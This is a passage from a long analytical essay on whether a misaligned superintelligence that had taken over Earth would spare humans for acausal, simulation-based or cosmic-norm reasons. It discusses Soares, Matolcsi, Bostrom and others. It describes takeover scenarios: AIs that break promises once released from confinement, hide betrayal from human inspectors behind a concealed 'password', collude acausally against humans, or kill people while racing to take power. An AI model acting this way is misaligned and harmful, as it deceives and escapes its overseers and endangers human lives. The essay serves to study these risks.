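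Oesterheld suggests that players further down might avoid this by not thinking about what the others will do. This is plausible for humans, but it is hard to imagine a superintelligence overlooking the argument.

An AI on Earth probably couldn't be sure how its power ranked. Something stronger might be hiding, or might be so far away that its light hasn't arrived. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations may have a reason to hide, because if they all showed their power, the strongest would realize it had nothing to fear. One reader of Alexander's story thought a superintelligence's location would soon matter more than its age, since its growth would depend on how many star systems it could reach. That would make an AI's rank even harder to infer.

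Uncertainty can protect humans while it lasts. An AI would have to decide what to do with them soon after taking control, when it knew least about the universe, but it could reconsider later. If it explored a million galaxies without meeting anyone, it might conclude that *q* had become very small, and it would still have the power to harm humans.

A commenter on Critch's 2023 post expected interest in cooperation to decline gradually with power, from the powerless, who would gladly cooperate to avoid destruction, to the all-powerful, who would probably have no interest if they knew they were all-powerful. The commenter thought that uncertainty about relative power would partly offset this decline, as would beings with a sense of honor who punished bad behavior even when doing so harmed them. But the commenter saw no reason why these effects should exactly cancel the advantage of greater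 power.

The standard remedy is to be updateless. If the players on the ladder could commit before learning their positions, all of them would commit to giving. An updateless player 1 keeps to that policy even though she knows she will get nothing in return. The others can predict that she will give, so their own giving doesn't unravel. An agent that isn't updateless drops the policy once it learns that it is at the top. Whether a real misaligned AI would be updateless is a question for premise 5.

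Even an updateless agent keeps the policy only if it benefits on average across all the positions it might have had. It does on the ladder, because a gift that costs the giver $2 is worth $5 to the recipient. But stars and planets may not be worth more to the recipient than to the giver. As one reader of Alexander's story pointed out, an AI that values every additional paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of filling the whole universe with paperclips to the certainty of filling half of it.

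Suppose two AIs of this type are equally likely to be the stronger one, and one star is at stake. The stronger AI takes the star unless a norm lets the weaker one keep it. Each AI expects half a star either way, so the norm gains them nothing unless it prevents a wasteful fight. If each additional star were worth less than the one before, the norm would help, because the star would matter more to the AI that had fewer.

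An AI of middling strength could still benefit from the norm, since it might give up one planet and be allowed to keep a thousand stars. But a stronger agent would have to give up those thousand stars, so the norm moves resources from stronger agents to weaker ones without adding to the total. For AIs that want as many paperclips or thumbtacks as possible, without limit, the average gain may be close to zero, in which case being updateless gives them no reason to spare anyone.

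This weakens premise 4 for the kind of AI in the standard example. The AI would give up little by leaving humans sunlight, but that supports the argument only if the AI can expect something worth more in return.

### Distant civilizations that care about the weak

Some civilizations may care directly about what happens to weak beings elsewhere. Alexander imagines a trade much like Critch's exchange of paperclips for animal welfare. A superintelligence that wants paperclips spares a small, undeveloped civilization, and in exchange a more caring superintelligence in another universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. This deal could work even if the paperclip maker knew it was the strongest agent in its universe, because its partner provides paperclips that it couldn't make itself.

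Slate Star Codex gives three reasons why the superintelligences in the pact would care about mortals. Altruistic species will have built some of them, so the combined values they pursue will include altruistic ones. Mortals may also build a superintelligence that joins the pact and asks the others to be kind to its makers. And the members might offer provisional membership to mortals who advance the pact's goals in their own universe.

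The last two reasons would not help humans much after a takeover. The superintelligence they built would be the one threatening them, and they would find it difficult to advance anyone's goals without its permission, so their best hope would be altruism from distant civilizations.

Suppose misaligned AIs outnumber caring civilizations by a million to one, and each caring civilization devotes a thousandth of one star's output to whatever merciful AIs want. If all the AIs are merciful, each gets a billionth of a star's output, about twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. The AI also has to believe that the reward depends on its choice. If mercy raised its chance of a reward by only 40 percentage points, the expected reward would fall to 4 parts in ten billion, which is slightly less than the sunlight it would give up and far less than it would lose from a serious delay.

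These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reply depends on which civilizations and AIs exist. If most civilizations lose control to misaligned AIs, as Wei Dai fears, there may be few civilizations that care about humans and very many AIs for them to compensate.

Caring civilizations could also refuse to deal with AIs that kill the weak, the kind of embargo that Critch mentions. Such an AI would lose all its expected gains from acausal trade, which could be much larger than any single reward for sparing Earth.

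An embargo has practical problems, though. The civilizations taking part would have to predict which AIs kill the weak without ever observing them, and give up beneficial trades with those AIs. Each civilization would do better to keep trading and leave the refusing to others. If enough of them did, the killers would lose very little. An embargo also wouldn't deter an AI that never expected to gain from acausal trade. Issawiki describes worlds ruled by such AIs as isolated pockets that superintelligences elsewhere can't influence. Acausal trade could also give an AI reasons to take Earth as well as to spare it, because civilizations with other tastes might offer something in return for whatever the AI could build from the planet's matter.

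### Many other cheap demands

Yudkowsky's main point about the $77 is that something being cheap is not a reason to do it. Arnault could spend $77 fewer than three billion times before his money ran out, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on. The AI is in the same position, since the sun's output would cover only about 2.2 billion demands as large as Earth's sunlight. If Anyone Builds It makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could keep such a pile in your house with almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't.

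The acausal argument gives the AI a reason to spare humans, because doing so might make stronger agents more likely to spare it. But the argument could give a similar reason for a vast number of other policies. A stronger agent could conceivably spare only those that leave every asteroid in its orbit, or only those that build a monument to every extinct species. Each of these policies has the same *q* and *L* as sparing humans, so the AI can judge which policies are worth following only from *d*.

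Suppose the AI thinks it 10 percent likely that it is at the mercy of a stronger agent, and that following the right policy would then raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. Following the right policy is worth a thousandth of everything it has. If a million policies are equally likely to be the right one, each is worth a billionth, which is still enough to justify leaving Earth its sunlight. If there are ten million, each is worth a ten-billionth, and the AI should follow none that would require giving up as much as Earth's sunlight.

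The AI wants stronger agents to spare the weak, so a correlation between its choice and theirs is easier to believe in for this norm than for a norm of leaving asteroids alone. But the AI could instead follow the narrower policy of sparing weaker superintelligences. It also wants stronger agents to follow that policy, and could follow it while taking Earth from humans.

Oesterheld's warning about exclusion applies here. An AI that denies a norm's protection to everyone weaker than itself has some reason to expect stronger agents to exclude it too. That reason is weaker if the AI's criterion for exclusion doesn't look arbitrary. Excluding beings that can't take part in acausal cooperation would not look arbitrary, and the AI could be confident that it would still be protected, but it is much less clear whether humans would be.

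## Whether a misaligned AI would take part

Fear of a stronger agent gives an AI a reason to spare weaker ones only if the AI thinks its own choice has some bearing on what distant strangers choose. According to Premise 5, a misaligned AI would think this, and would spare humans because it expected more paperclips that way. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, gives the standard rebuttal in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He argues against people who expect, on game-theoretic grounds, that a paperclip maker would leave humanity a few stars. He thinks they imagine that agents with a logical decision theory are friendly to one another, when such agents cooperate only to get more of what they want.

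### Releasing an AI that might keep its word

Soares explains this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Box B always holds $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because nothing she does now can change what is in them. A logical decision theorist takes only box A because the prediction depends on how she reasons. The amounts match those in the twin game, so she should leave box B whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. In Soares's variant, both boxes are full regardless of the prediction. The logical decision theorist now takes both because leaving box B no longer gains her anything.

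Suppose a woman has a paperclip-maximizing AI locked in a computer, and it offers her half the universe if she lets it out. She reads its code without fully understanding it and decides there is a 50 percent chance that it will keep its word. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than she expects from the next misaligned AI someone builds, so she releases it. But she would also have released an AI that planned to betray her, because it would have looked the same to her. The AI therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise and can make twice as many paperclips by breaking it.

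More generally, let *h* be the chance that she releases an AI that would keep its word, and *t* the chance that she releases one that looks the same to her but would break it. In a bargain where the AI promises her a share *s* of the universe, it does better by being honest only if (1 − *s*)*h* > *t*. If it promises half the universe, she must be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI as the dishonest one. In the example, *h* and *t* are equal, so the AI doesn't do better by being honest, whatever share it promises.

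The AI would gain from letting others read its intentions, but it would gain more from only appearing to. Soares imagines a mind with a few extra parts that a human inspector overlooks and an alien superintelligence recognizes as a password. The AI cooperates only with those who can find the password and betrays everyone else. Someone who understood minds well enough to rule this out could probably build an AI with the right goals, and wouldn't need to bargain with this one. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

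Acausal cooperation could also work against the humans. One commenter on Soares's essay imagined people who refuse to release a paperclip-making AI unless it leaves them half the universe. The paperclip maker knows that if it stays locked up, another laboratory will soon release an AI that wants staples. The two AIs can make an acausal deal in which the paperclip maker refuses the humans' terms and the staple maker, once released, turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs do better than they would have if the paperclip maker had accepted, and the humans get nothing.

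### Third parties who can see the betrayal

The woman can't tell an honest AI from a traitor, but an acausal norm doesn't depend on her, because other civilizations and their superintelligences would uphold it. Some of them may be able to predict very well how a paperclip maker will treat humans. The password can't hide the betrayal from them, because they can read it. So Soares's argument about bargaining with humans doesn't directly refute the case for a norm, but it does raise the question of whether these other civilizations and superintelligences would care.

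Soares discusses this with a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. If the rock is the only opponent, a logical decision theorist defects. But suppose 10 percent of her opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Let mutual cooperation pay $2, mutual defection $1, and defecting against a cooperator $3. If she cooperates with everyone, she gets $2 each time. If she exploits the rocks, she gets $3 from them and $1 from everyone else, or $1.20 on average, so she should cooperate with rocks too. With these payoffs, exploiting the rocks is better once they make up more than half of her opponents.

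Humans who launch an AI they can't predict are much like the rock, and Soares doubts that many aliens would punish anyone who exploits a rock. He also thinks we should weigh opponents by how many paperclips they can offer rather than by their number. If sparing humans would leave them half of the reachable universe, he doubts that all the aliens together would offer the AI enough to make up for the loss.

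That is a good answer to someone who expects humans to get half the universe, but most people who hope for mercy expect far less. One commenter complained that most of the essay is about half the universe, even though its stated topic is a tiny share, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. The commenter agreed with Soares about large shares but still thought a tiny one was fairly likely.

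Soares also considers a bargain for a single star system. By the condition above, so small a share needs only a minute difference between *h* and *t*. He replies that the AI could study the woman afterwards, perhaps with brain scans, and confirm that she never looked in the right place. He thinks this would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, enough to bring the chance that her choice was sensitive to the AI's honesty below 1 in 10²². This reply, too, concerns only a bargain with humans. About third parties, he concedes that some friendly aliens might have so much matter that they would build great piles of paperclips in exchange for a few spared species. He thinks it is at least as plausible that aliens nearby would buy stored scans of human brains from the AI, in an ordinary trade after everyone was dead. In both cases, he says, humans would owe their survival to the aliens' compassion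 rather than to the AI's decision theory.

Third parties might also not object if an AI harmed humans. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* suggested that humans may already count as defectors because of how they treat animals, in which case others could defect against them without breaking any norm.

If third parties enforced the norm by threatening to harm AIs that broke it, the norm could fail to influence the AIs best suited to acausal cooperation. Soares's strong guess is that an agent with a logical decision theory refuses to give in to threats because giving in would invite more of them. If he is right, distant civilizations would have to offer such an AI something it wants, or withhold trades they would otherwise have made with it.

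### How much decision theory the argument needs

A commenter on Soares's essay hoped that an updateless AI might choose its policy as if it didn't know which agent it was, or even what it valued. Such an AI would have a reason to look after humans, since it would be choosing as if it could turn out to be one of them.

Another reader replied that this takes updatelessness much too far. By the time an AI could adopt such a policy, it would know what it wanted and have no incentive to pretend otherwise. This reader thought two other routes were easier. Evidential cooperation in large worlds needs little more than a decision theory that cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and several rival theories do that. Trade based on simulations also works under a wide range of theories. The first commenter agreed that extreme updatelessness was unlikely, and had only meant that it was the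 most plausible way for updateless decision theory in particular to help humans.

### Paying an AI that may be in a simulation

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a reply to Soares, contains the most detailed proposal for trade based on simulations. Suppose that humanity, or a civilization much like it, builds a superintelligence that does what its makers intended, and they settle a large part of the universe. They then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, which are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over its world. If the AI leaves the simulated people alone, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it can expect at most a server to run on.

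A paperclip maker that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let *r* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability *r* and loses one with probability 1 − *r*. So it should spare them if 10*r* > 1 − *r*, which means *r* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

To earn the reward, the AI must also change its own code so that it will never harm the humans, and do so before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. This requirement addresses a problem with the argument from stronger agents, which weakens as an AI explores the universe and learns how its strength compares with that of other agents.

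The trade is between worlds where humanity keeps control of AI and worlds where it doesn't. Both sides can gain because many people care much more about whether everyone on Earth dies than about owning ten more planets among billions. An AI that only wants to make paperclips values every planet equally, so it would give up Earth in exchange for ten other planets.

Matolcsi's plan needs only one faction of rich descendants who still care about the people who lost. Civilizations don't have to converge on a norm, and the AI doesn't have to regard humans as fellow cooperators. The plan could also work on an AI that follows causal decision theory, since an AI in a simulation would cause its own reward by behaving well. Matolcsi gives this as his reason for running the simulations, even though an ideal reasoner might need only a prediction that the reward would be given. But the plan requires someone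 to provide that reward, whereas a norm could in principle protect humans without one.

Commenters doubted that anyone would keep the promise, because people living today can't bind their descendants, who will be safe and may prefer to keep the planets. One critic compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honor a solemn childhood vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The critic wasn't persuaded, because a future utilitarian may have a use for every planet.

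Another commenter pointed out that an AI could run simulations too. After taking over the universe, it could simulate many young AIs that ignore humans and come to no harm, so that its earlier self would have thought it was probably in one of these simulations. If humans had only a small chance of keeping control, the AI would win this contest in most worlds. The commenter concluded that humans can expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning, however many simulations they run. Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner, but he thought it might matter to the AI that humans actually build.

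### Caring about choices it cannot affect

To follow a norm for acausal reasons, an AI needs a decision theory that gives weight to distant agents it can't affect. The usual argument that AIs will have such a theory is that agents who have one do better. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. If AIs often face such problems, training and competition should favor those that take one box.

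DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputes this, although he is sympathetic to taking one box. He thinks real examples of Newcomb's problem are rare. Soares had argued that they are everywhere, because people constantly reveal how they are going to decide. For example, a job candidate who knows she will be bold in the interview looks confident as she walks in, and the interviewer warms to her before she speaks. DiGiovanni answers that deciding to be bold causes her to look confident, so a causal decision theorist can see that and decide to be bold too.

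A causal decision theorist can also commit in advance. If two programs can read each other's code, one that follows causal decision theory can adopt the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me", because adopting it causes the other program to cooperate. One commenter asked whether this amounts to selection for acausal decision theory, since the causal agents end up acting like acausal ones. DiGiovanni replied that they act that way only where others can respond to the commitment. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that made no commitment before the coin toss only loses money by paying.

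Distant civilizations can't observe any commitment the AI makes, so making one has no causal effect on them. An AI could therefore learn to cooperate very well with everyone it meets and still have no tendency to cooperate with anyone it can't meet.

Some training methods seem to push AIs away from taking only one box. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Under certain assumptions, one large family of these methods can settle only on policies that still look best after everyone else has correctly predicted them. Taking one box isn't such a policy, because once the predictor has filled box A, taking both boxes gets $1,000 more.

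Scott Garrabrant described how a learner could come to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate, but the learner occasionally defects at random to find out what happens. The opponent can't foresee a random choice, so it cooperates and the learner gets a higher payoff. The learner gradually defects more often, the opponent comes to expect this, and eventually both defect.

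These results describe idealized learners. A language model also learns from a great deal of human writing, including arguments for taking one box and for taking both in Newcomb's problem. Its answers to that problem may reflect what it has read, and would be weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would do with a planet at stake. A superintelligence could also reconsider its decision theory after training. DiGiovanni claims only that no neutral test of success favors the acausal theories, so we can't assume that a more intelligent AI would adopt one. He adds that two agents who accept the same theory may still reason very differently in practice, because they model the situation differently or rely on different evidence. Their choices might then be only weakly linked.

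One commenter on Soares's essay noted that evolution among many groups might favor a more generous theory. But an AI that had taken over its planet would have no competing groups, and might not face any until it met aliens, long after it had decided what to do with humans.

### Goals that strangers can serve

The AI must also want something that distant agents can provide. The paperclip maker is a convenient example because it wants paperclips everywhere. Soares expects a trained AI to pursue things that happened to correlate with reward during training, and these could easily include purely local goals, such as its own survival.

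Local goals are less of a problem for Matolcsi's simulation-based trade. If an AI mainly wants to survive, and it may be in a simulation, its simulators can offer it survival. He thinks humans could demand much more from this kind of AI than from a paperclip maker, because it would have little use for the last few planets. He would even ask it to hand over power to a successor that had human values and promised to protect it. So such an AI could be a very good candidate for simulation-based trade despite being a poor one for acausal norms.

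Distant agents also have to know what to provide. When a commenter suggested that humans in more fortunate worlds could give a misaligned AI something in return for sparing Earth, Soares replied that perhaps 1 percent of misaligned AIs want paperclips, 1 percent want giant gold obelisks, and so on. He said the surviving humans would have trouble working out which AI had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answers that they don't need to know. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of AI, each controlling one Earth. If the survivors can work out what kinds there are, they can use ten planets for the goals of each. Every AI then gives up one planet and gets ten back, whichever Earth it controls.

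Some AIs might have goals too terrible for their simulators to serve. Matolcsi finds it plausible that an AI, because it was trained on human data, would have strong preferences about what happens to humans and other sentient beings, and that rewarding it with ten planets would be an atrocity. He suggests that the simulators look for a substitute. If the AI most enjoyed hunting foxes, for example, they could offer it 30 planets of robot foxes that feel nothing instead of 10 planets of real ones. But for some AIs no acceptable substitute may exist, and such an AI would have no reason to expect anything from caring civilizations. It might still find partners among civilizations that shared its tastes, but they would be unlikely to ask it to spare anyone.

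### Believing in agents it has never seen

An AI has little reason to act for the sake of distant agents unless it thinks they exist and respond to choices like its own. The first condition may be easier to meet, since a superintelligence would know more cosmology than we do, and a large enough universe almost certainly contains other minds. Noosphere89 (2022) argued in *Logical Decision Theories* that in an infinite universe, infinitely many humans and their allies have unlimited resources to trade with, so they and the misaligned AIs would split everything equally. A commenter replied that one can give unequal weights to two infinite groups, so the humans could still have much less bargaining power.

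On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches, and humans might keep control of AI in some of them. Soares thinks these branches could have extremely little weight. If success depends on 75 even-odds quantum events all going the right way, the successful branches have about 1/(4 × 10²²) of the total weight. The survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the humans in the other branches, even if they spent everything they had. Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that split off from now on. In his view, the relevant figure is how often civilizations roughly like ours succeed, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago, and he doubts that they succeed so rarely.

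Soares asks why distant agents running simulations would reward an AI for kindness to humans, when they could as easily reward it for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that anyone who simulates Earth just before advanced AI is probably a descendant of a civilization much like ours, and that such descendants are at least as likely as misaligned AIs to be interested in that moment. He accepts that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all. It might also dismiss the idea of giving up a real planet for beings it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with that attitude couldn't plan well enough to take over the world, but admits that some people who are very shrewd about politics would never take such an argument seriously.

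### Whether ignoring the norms would be a mistake

A reader asked Critch whether an AI that didn't discover and obey acausal norms could achieve its own goals better by joining the acausal economy. If so, there would be some hope that a more intelligent AI would correct the mistake.

The AI might well lose something by ignoring the norms. Cooperators can exclude agents who don't cooperate, and one reader of *Acausal normalcy* expected anyone who tried to exploit the norms to drop out automatically.

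But people who accept different decision theories would disagree about whether this loss was a mistake. Suppose that AIs that spare the weak give up one unit of what they want by doing so, gain ten from distant cooperators, and typically end up with 110. AIs that don't spare the weak end up with 101. An evidential reasoner would say that the second group chose badly. A causal reasoner would say that the second group was unlucky but made no mistake, because distant agents had already decided not to help it, and an AI without their help could get 101 units by taking the planet and only 100 by sparing it. A causal reasoner says the same about Newcomb's problem, where someone who finds box A empty would have gained nothing by leaving box B behind.

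Greater intelligence would lead an AI to stop ignoring the norms only if the AI already accepted a theory on which ignoring them can be a mistake. Even then, ignoring them would be a mistake only if they covered humans and the AI gained more than it lost by following them.

### Before it does irreversible harm

The AI also has to work all this out in time. One commenter on Critch's 2023 post thought that acausal norms could be discovered but were of no use at present. A norm can hold among parties in equilibrium, meaning that each does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. The commenter compared the wider acausal world to an ancient jungle that may be in equilibrium with itself, and humans to foolish explorers who have just walked in. In the commenter's view, there is no such equilibrium in the years before a superintelligence takes over, when unprepared people make ruinous deals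 with minds they don't understand. Critch agreed and added that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

Haste makes this worse, because an AI trying to take over before humans or a rival AI can stop it may find that the quickest way involves weapons of mass destruction. Under Matolcsi's plan, it would lose part of its ten planets for every death it caused, but he accepts that this loss is negligible compared with a better chance of winning the whole universe. The commenter who defended a tiny share for humans also conceded that even an AI willing to set something aside for them might kill hundreds of millions in a conflict, or because it was racing other misaligned AIs.

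Once it was secure, the AI would have a good reason to slow down. It could spare humans now and still kill them later, but it couldn't undo killing them if it then concluded that it should have spared them. Matolcsi also expects a sensible AI to think for some time before sending out probes that it might lose control of. It could keep humans alive while it thought, and perhaps build its first factories on Mars.

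The AI may lose little by waiting. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilizations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the yearly loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Suppose the AI sees a one in a million chance that further thought would show sparing humans to be worth a thousandth of everything it could ever have. Then it should be willing to give up a billionth of everything to find out. It would lose that much in five years at Ord's rate, or in about five weeks at the higher rate. But this calculation applies only to an AI that has already won. During the takeover, five weeks could be long enough for a rival to defeat it.

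## What humans could expect under cosmic norms

Suppose cosmic norms exist and the paperclip maker follows them. Premise 6 holds if humans then get something worth having. Whether they do depends on who shapes the norms and what those beings want.

### Why Bostrom expects a cosmic host

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because one could exist in several ways. If we live in a simulation, someone is running it. If the universe is infinite, or just enormous, it very likely contains advanced civilizations, even if none are in the part we can see. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. A god would also count as a host, and so would a superintelligence that humans build in the future.

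The future superintelligence might not protect humans. If the AI that takes over Earth were the most powerful being anywhere, its preferences would dominate the cosmos, so it could do whatever it wanted without violating the host's norms.

If the host has many members, they might be completely united or work at cross-purposes. Bostrom suggests that they could come to share values as they mature, work out rules when they meet, or model one another's choices, as in Critch's account. Even enemies could support the same norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting.

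How a norm arises affects what it can cover. Civilizations in contact may be able to check only what happens at the border between them, according to the 2026 essay that set out Bostrom's assumptions as a series. Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory, so the treatment of humans would be among the hardest things to check. Civilizations that predict each other by reasoning alone don't need to inspect anything, but the essay describes this as the most speculative way for norms to form.

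Bostrom thinks humans have both prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that powerful beings may treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave. One moral reason is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. Another is that the host might know more about morality than we do, as it does about nearly everything else. We might also owe it the deference newcomers owe to those already there. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

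This example is persuasive partly because an open window does you little harm. If the other passengers wanted your bed, you would have much less reason to defer to them.

### What the host may want

Bostrom concludes that humans should build superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms and contributes to the common good without insisting too much on getting its way. He compares this to raising a child to be a good citizen. The norms might allow each citizen to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, so humans whose AI was a good citizen could hope for a share.

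Bostrom also thinks the host may want humans to build superintelligence, as long as it is reasonably cooperative. Humans know little about cosmic norms, often have no wish to follow them, and control almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms, understand the reasons for them, and act on them across a large region. An AI that fully shared the host's aims would be a particularly safe choice, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

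The host might also object to delays that greatly raise the chance that humans never build superintelligence. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and its competitors will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because public opposition to AI could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could gain power.

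Bostrom tentatively thinks the mere passage of time matters much less to the host, even though he estimates that around 60 million people die each year. So the host he describes could care a great deal about whether humans build superintelligence but rather little about what happens to them in the meantime. He doesn't claim the host would be hostile to humans, but it would have less use for them once the AI existed.

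### How much human interests would count

Bostrom warns that it may be wrong as well as unwise to care only about humans and other life on Earth, or to insist that our own norms prevail at all costs. He lists several ways the host might divide influence among its members: one vote per person, per civilization, or per unit of energy or computation, perhaps with extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. He thinks we shouldn't pick the rule that seems fairest to us and demand that everyone else accept it.

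The rule for allocating votes matters greatly to humans. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If votes were proportional to energy use, an AI that captured all of the sun's output would have about 19 trillion times as many votes as humanity would today. With one vote per civilization, the two would be equal, but only if humans still counted as a separate civilization. The AI might claim to be what human civilization had become, and cast humanity's vote itself.

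A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argued that evidential cooperation in large worlds already implies that the commenter's own values should affect their actions only slightly, because they are one sample among countless others. If the paperclip maker followed the compromise, it would also give paperclips very little weight, and whether humans kept Earth would depend on what everyone else wanted.

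Much therefore depends on who belongs to the host. Bostrom considers the possibility that most of its members are misaligned AIs. He says that, for all we know, nearly all failures to align an AI might produce the same goal. The host might then prefer that humans fail too, since this would add a member with that goal. But if failures produce AIs with different goals that all require unlimited resources, the host may prefer that humans succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. For example, most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies.

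Suppose a newcomer controls 100 galaxies. If it has humanlike values, it might keep a few and use the rest for other members' goals in return for fairly little. A resource-hungry AI would want something worth a whole galaxy for each one it gave up. Bostrom's host therefore has a reason to want humans to align their AI, but this doesn't help humans once they have failed. The fact that humans are easy to satisfy is then also a reason to give them very little.

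Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, considers whether a morality shaped by the powerful would leave the weak at their mercy. He suggests how norms protecting the weak could have arisen. One elite faction might have offered ordinary people protection in exchange for support against a rival faction. Altruistic people could also have used their influence to get such norms adopted, and they can help the weak with their own resources even when no norm requires it.

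The bargain with an elite works only if the weak are useful allies, and humans would not be useful in a contest between galactic powers. Altruism could still help humans. Bostrom imagines a "cosmic welfare norm" that gives them a small budget for their own desires, or a generous member of the host that donates some of its influence to them. He expects that humans' influence on cosmic norms might be quite modest.

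### Whether a norm would protect creators

In the same 2022 work, Bostrom says we may want an AI to "cherish its parents" and look after us in our old age, and that even a little of this might help us a lot. He is describing part of a goal that humans would deliberately give their AI. The makers of a misaligned AI have failed to give it that goal, so they would need the host to support a norm that protected them.

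Nearly every AI had makers, so the question of how to treat them would arise all over the cosmos in much the same form. This gives such a norm an advantage over many others, and partly answers Wei Dai's worry that civilizations would not all be asking the same moral questions. But we still don't know what answer they would give.

Members of the cosmic host that had kept control of their own AIs would have good reason to support the norm against killing one's makers. So would anyone running simulations, since they are makers too. AIs that killed their makers would have less reason to support it. They might be willing to condemn what they did, as people sometimes support rules they broke when they were young, but they would have no makers left to protect and little to gain.

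An AI could still gain from the norm if it expected to build a successor. An AI that has just taken over has seen its makers fail to control something cleverer than themselves, and it could fail in the same way. If it spares its makers, that is some evidence that its successor will spare it. This correlation is more plausible than one with aliens, because the AI would design the successor itself. However, the AI wouldn't need the norm if it knew how to build a loyal successor, and if it didn't, it could usually wait until it had learned. The norm would be most useful to an AI that had to build a successor in a hurry, perhaps because a rival was catching up.

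The host as a whole might have a different reason to protect makers. Bostrom's host wants young civilizations to build AIs, and some will refuse if they expect their AIs to kill them. A promise of protection could persuade them, but only if they could predict it and took it into account. As Bostrom says, cosmic norms may have little influence on humans at present. People are also already building advanced AI without such a promise, so the host would gain little by offering one to civilizations like ours.

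An AI might also spare its makers to protect its reputation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that even a misaligned AI might avoid acts that would look bad to observers it could meet in the future. This would work only if those observers could find out what it had done and disapproved of it, and some might not disapprove because they had done the same.

It is also unclear whether the makers are the few thousand employees of one company, everyone whose writing the AI learned from, or the whole species. Even if the norm covered everyone, an AI could cherish humans and still take over their decisions, as grown children often end up doing when they look after very old parents.

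### Whether humans have broken the norms themselves

Humans could lose a norm's protection by violating it. Possible violations include their treatment of animals and of AI. People alter, copy and delete AI systems without asking them. If some of these systems have interests that count morally, a cosmic host made up largely of AIs might take this seriously. Bostrom suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about every year, so any such violation would be growing quickly.

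Humans might also offend the host by preventing superintelligence, or by carelessly building one that came into conflict with everyone else. Bostrom adds that the host may judge both a decision and how humans reached it, and that game theory may be "morally suspect". If so, humans who respected cosmic norms only to gain protection might get little credit for it.

A norm that withdrew all protection from anyone who had ever broken it would protect hardly anyone. AIs that had killed their makers would have a reason to oppose it, since it would certainly not protect them. A milder response to violations seems more likely to win support. Most legal systems similarly restrain offenders without killing them. An AI could stop humans from creating or mistreating other minds and otherwise leave humans alone. Humans would survive but lose some of their self-government.

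### Minimal norms and a possible bargain

The 2026 essay on Bostrom's assumptions proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative, reflective civilizations might share:

- Keep accurate beliefs and avoid self-deception.
- Give some moral weight to every being whose interests count, with more weight where more is at stake.
- Give priority to preventing extreme suffering.
- Cooperate with others to the extent that one's choices are linked to theirs.
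- Prefer reversible actions, and avoid destroying anything valuable for good.

An AI could follow every one of these norms and still take Earth. If numbers matter, enough contented AIs would outweigh humanity. A norm against suffering doesn't rule out killing people painlessly. Cooperation protects humans only as far as human choices are linked to those of superintelligences, which may not be very far. The preference for reversible actions is the most promising, because extinction is usually irreversible. But an AI that had recorded every human mind in full detail could argue that extinction was reversible because it could bring everyone back.

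The essay also sketches a bargain in which humans build an AI that follows cosmic norms and, in exchange, the AI looks after human interests. Humans have some leverage because this part of the universe might never get such an AI without them. The AI might also value humanity for its diversity or its place in history.

The essay calls this idea half-baked, and it relies on the same contentious assumptions about evidence, uncertainty and universe-wide goals as premises 4 and 5. A paperclip maker raises a further problem, because humans' side of the bargain is to build an AI that respects cosmic norms. People who build a paperclip maker by accident haven't done that, unless it happens to follow the norms anyway.

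### What language models choose

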